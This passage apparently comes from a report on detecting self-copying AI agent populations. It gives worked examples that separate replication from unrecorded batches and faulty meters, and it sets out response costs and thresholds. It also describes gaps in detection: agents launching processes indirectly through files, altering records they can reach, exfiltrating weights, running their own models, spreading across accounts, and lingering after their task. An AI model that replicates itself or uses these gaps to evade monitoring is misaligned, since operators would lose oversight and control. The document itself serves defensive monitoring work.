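Operators can't assume that their systems keep such records. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a test with 20 workers under a single parent. One of the system's two ways of recording runs stored no parent identity, even when the child's environment contained it. The other stored it, but the researchers had not yet demonstrated that method from start to finish.

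Processes that an agent starts indirectly are harder to trace. An agent can write a file that a different program reads later, so the new process has no visible link to the agent. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a tool that works inside the operating system's kernel and follows files as well as processes. In one test, it connected an agent to a background process that tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main task had ended. Tracing copies between machines also requires records that span those machines. *ExecWeave* (2026) lists records that span machines and organizations as future work.

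The launch system should write the parent records, because agents may alter records they can reach, as some did during the Hugging Face incident. It could also refuse to start anything without a valid parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design in which every generation either has exactly one authorizing parent or is a registered starting point. The design keeps a permanent list of family lines that have lost their authorization, so an operator can cut off an agent and all its descendants at once.

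### Three rises that look the same

Suppose the 100 unexplained instances vary with a standard deviation of 10, and the count begins to rise at hour zero. The cause could be any of these:

- A batch. Someone runs a script that launches 64 agents but forgets to enter it in the schedule. The script works in stages, so 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64 agents are running in successive hours.
- A faulty meter. A software update makes machines report every instance twice. It has reached 1% of machines at hour zero, and that share doubles every hour until all machines have the update.
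- A copying group. One agent starts a copy of itself every hour, and so does every copy.

To make comparison easier, all three series have the same noise. From hour zero to hour six, each of them reads 97, 108, 107, 102, 125, 136 and 156. They then separate:

| Hour | Batch | Faulty meter | Copying group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 175 | 211 | 239 |
| 8 | 162 | 198 | 354 |
| 9 | 171 | 207 | 619 |

The test statistic is 2.9 at hour four and 9.3 at hour five, so the alarm comes at hour five in all three cases. A plain limit of three standard deviations would also have raised the alarm at hour five, which is normal when a quantity doubles between readings.

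An operator who sees only the total needs another three hours. At hour seven, the batch's reading of 175 is too low for hourly doubling, but its last few readings still fit a process that doubles every two hours. The faulty meter's reading of 211 is less than two standard deviations below the value expected from hourly doubling. At hour eight, both counts have stopped rising, and the copying group has grown from 32 agents to 256.

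Other meters can identify the double counting at hour five, when there are 136 records but only 104 distinct identifiers. If the fault also gives each duplicate a new identifier, the monitor can still detect it from token use, because 104 agents produce only 76% of the tokens that 136 would. If tokens per agent normally vary by 5%, that shortfall is nearly five standard deviations. This works only if the token meter is independent of the instance count. Spending calculated from token counts adds no further evidence.

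Token use doesn't distinguish the batch from the copying group, since both consist of real agents doing real work. Total spending is even less useful. If all agents cost the same to run, the copying group raises the service's spending over the previous 24 hours by less than 1% at hour seven and by 3.6% at hour nine.

The operator can immediately tell the batch from the copying group by checking parent records. At hour five, the script is the parent of all 32 agents in the batch. In the copying group, 31 of the 32 members have another agent as their parent, and the family tree has five generations of copies. Those 31 copies took 31 agent-hours to produce, so a is about 1 per hour, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 1.4, which corresponds to a doubling time between about 45 and 80 minutes. The total count gives almost no information about the growth rate at this point, because a rise in the excess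 from 25 to 36 could easily be noise.

| Evidence | When it gives a clear answer | Size of a copying group by then |
|---|---|---|
| Parent records, checked continuously | Hour 2, at the first copy of a copy | 4 |
| Parent records, checked after the alarm | Hour 5 | 32 |
| Distinct identifiers or tokens per agent | Hour 5, but only for the faulty meter | 32 |
| Total count | Hour 8 | 256 |

The first row applies only if ordinary agents on the service almost never produce copies of copies. If they often do, the operator has to test whether the number of such copies is growing, which takes longer.

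### Matching the response to the evidence

Before any checks, the alarm at hour five is weak evidence of copying. Suppose that in an average year the service has 12 unrecorded batches of this kind, four double-counting faults and one copying group, and that chance alone causes eight alarms. Then only one alarm in 25, or 4%, comes from a copying group.

Parent records rule out chance, the faulty meter and all ordinary batches. If one unrecorded batch in 100 legitimately contains several generations of agents, these records raise the probability of a copying group to 89%.

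The probability needed to justify a response depends on what the response costs if the alarm is false. If the next doubling would settle the question, acting now is better than waiting when the odds of growth exceed

cost of an unnecessary response / cost of one more doubling

At $250 per additional agent, one more doubling costs $8,000 when the group has 32 members and $64,000 when it has 256.

| Response | Cost if unnecessary | Probability needed at 32 agents | Probability needed at 256 agents |
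|---|---|---|---|
| Block new launches by the suspected agents for an hour | $200 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Pause those agents, keeping their memory | $2,000 | 20% | 3% |
| Delete them and cancel their access | $16,000 | 67% | 20% |
| Shut down the whole service | $400,000 | 98% | 86% |

An operator without parent records can therefore justify blocking launches at hour five, but not pausing the agents. With parent records, the operator can also justify pausing or deleting the agents, though not shutting down the service. Pausing them before deleting them preserves the evidence. The probability needed to justify each response falls as the group grows, so an operator who cannot find out more should still escalate if the count keeps doubling.

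Blocking launches also helps to identify the cause. A batch stops growing, as does a copying group that uses the normal launch system. The count from a faulty meter keeps rising because the update continues to spread. If the number of distinct agents keeps rising, they are starting by a route the operator doesn't control, which calls for a stronger response.

Cloud providers already offer limited, reversible responses. AWS recommends first stopping a Lambda loop by reducing the number of simultaneous runs allowed to zero. Google Cloud explains how customers can automatically stop or suspend a machine after a warning of cryptocurrency mining. According to Mitchell, Google itself first slows suspicious traffic, suspends a whole project only as a last resort, and lets customers appeal.

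The case for acting early depends heavily on the $250. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens a day for about $75, or roughly $3 an hour. If computing were the only cost, another 32 agents would cost about $100 for the next hour, and even the $200 block would need odds of two to one to be worthwhile. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* uses this narrow measure of the cost of delay, letting customers request credits for excess computing costs between the start of an attack and Google's notification. Agents that attack other companies or damage data can cause losses far greater than the cost of the computing power they use.

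### What the monitor would miss

The operator cannot directly count copies on machines outside its control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that these copies could become a shadow population that keeps running after its original task, and places this at the limit of what an organization that deploys agents can govern. The operator's best chance of detecting them is to notice the large outgoing transfer of the model's weights. After that, copies that still use the operator's model show up in its token counts, but copies that run their own model do not.

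For outside observers, Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting replication across infrastructure as highly valuable but hardly feasible without regulatory access to private data. Their experts considered traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models to be the most reliable signal, but so many legitimate programs use these models that traffic volume alone is weak evidence of replication. A model that runs entirely on its owner's hardware leaves almost no external trace.

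The monitor would also miss the kind of recruitment that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, because such recruitment changes neither the number of instances nor the parent records. The operator would need separate counts of messages and outside contacts to detect it.

Slow growth in a group of self-copying agents can be mistaken for rising customer demand. Suppose 100 ordinary agents increase by 10% in a month while a group of 10 copying agents doubles. The total rises from 110 to 130, or 18%, which could be a good month for the business. The weekly baseline would also gradually absorb the group. Comparing the number of agents with the number of paying customers would help. Parent records would also show the group growing, but only if the operator keeps them for months.

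A service at full capacity can hide even fast growth. If all 1,000 of its processors are busy, total use stays at 1,000 processor-hours per hour whether a copying group uses 10 of them or 500. The group's growth appears only in its share of the total and in longer waits for everyone else. Operators therefore need to record unmet demand, such as queued tasks and refused launches, alongside use.

Privacy and commercial secrecy limit who can combine these counts. A cloud provider sees machines and traffic but may not look inside them, while its customer knows which launches were planned. A group can also spread across several accounts so that no single account looks unusual. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that compute providers should keep records and act as intermediaries for AI regulation, which could help combine some of this information.

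Because figures on computing use are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. Such totals protect companies but make early growth harder to see. If ten similar companies with independent noise combine their counts, the total has about three times as much noise as one company's count. A group of agents copying itself at one company would then have to double another 1.7 times to stand out as clearly as it would in that company's own count.
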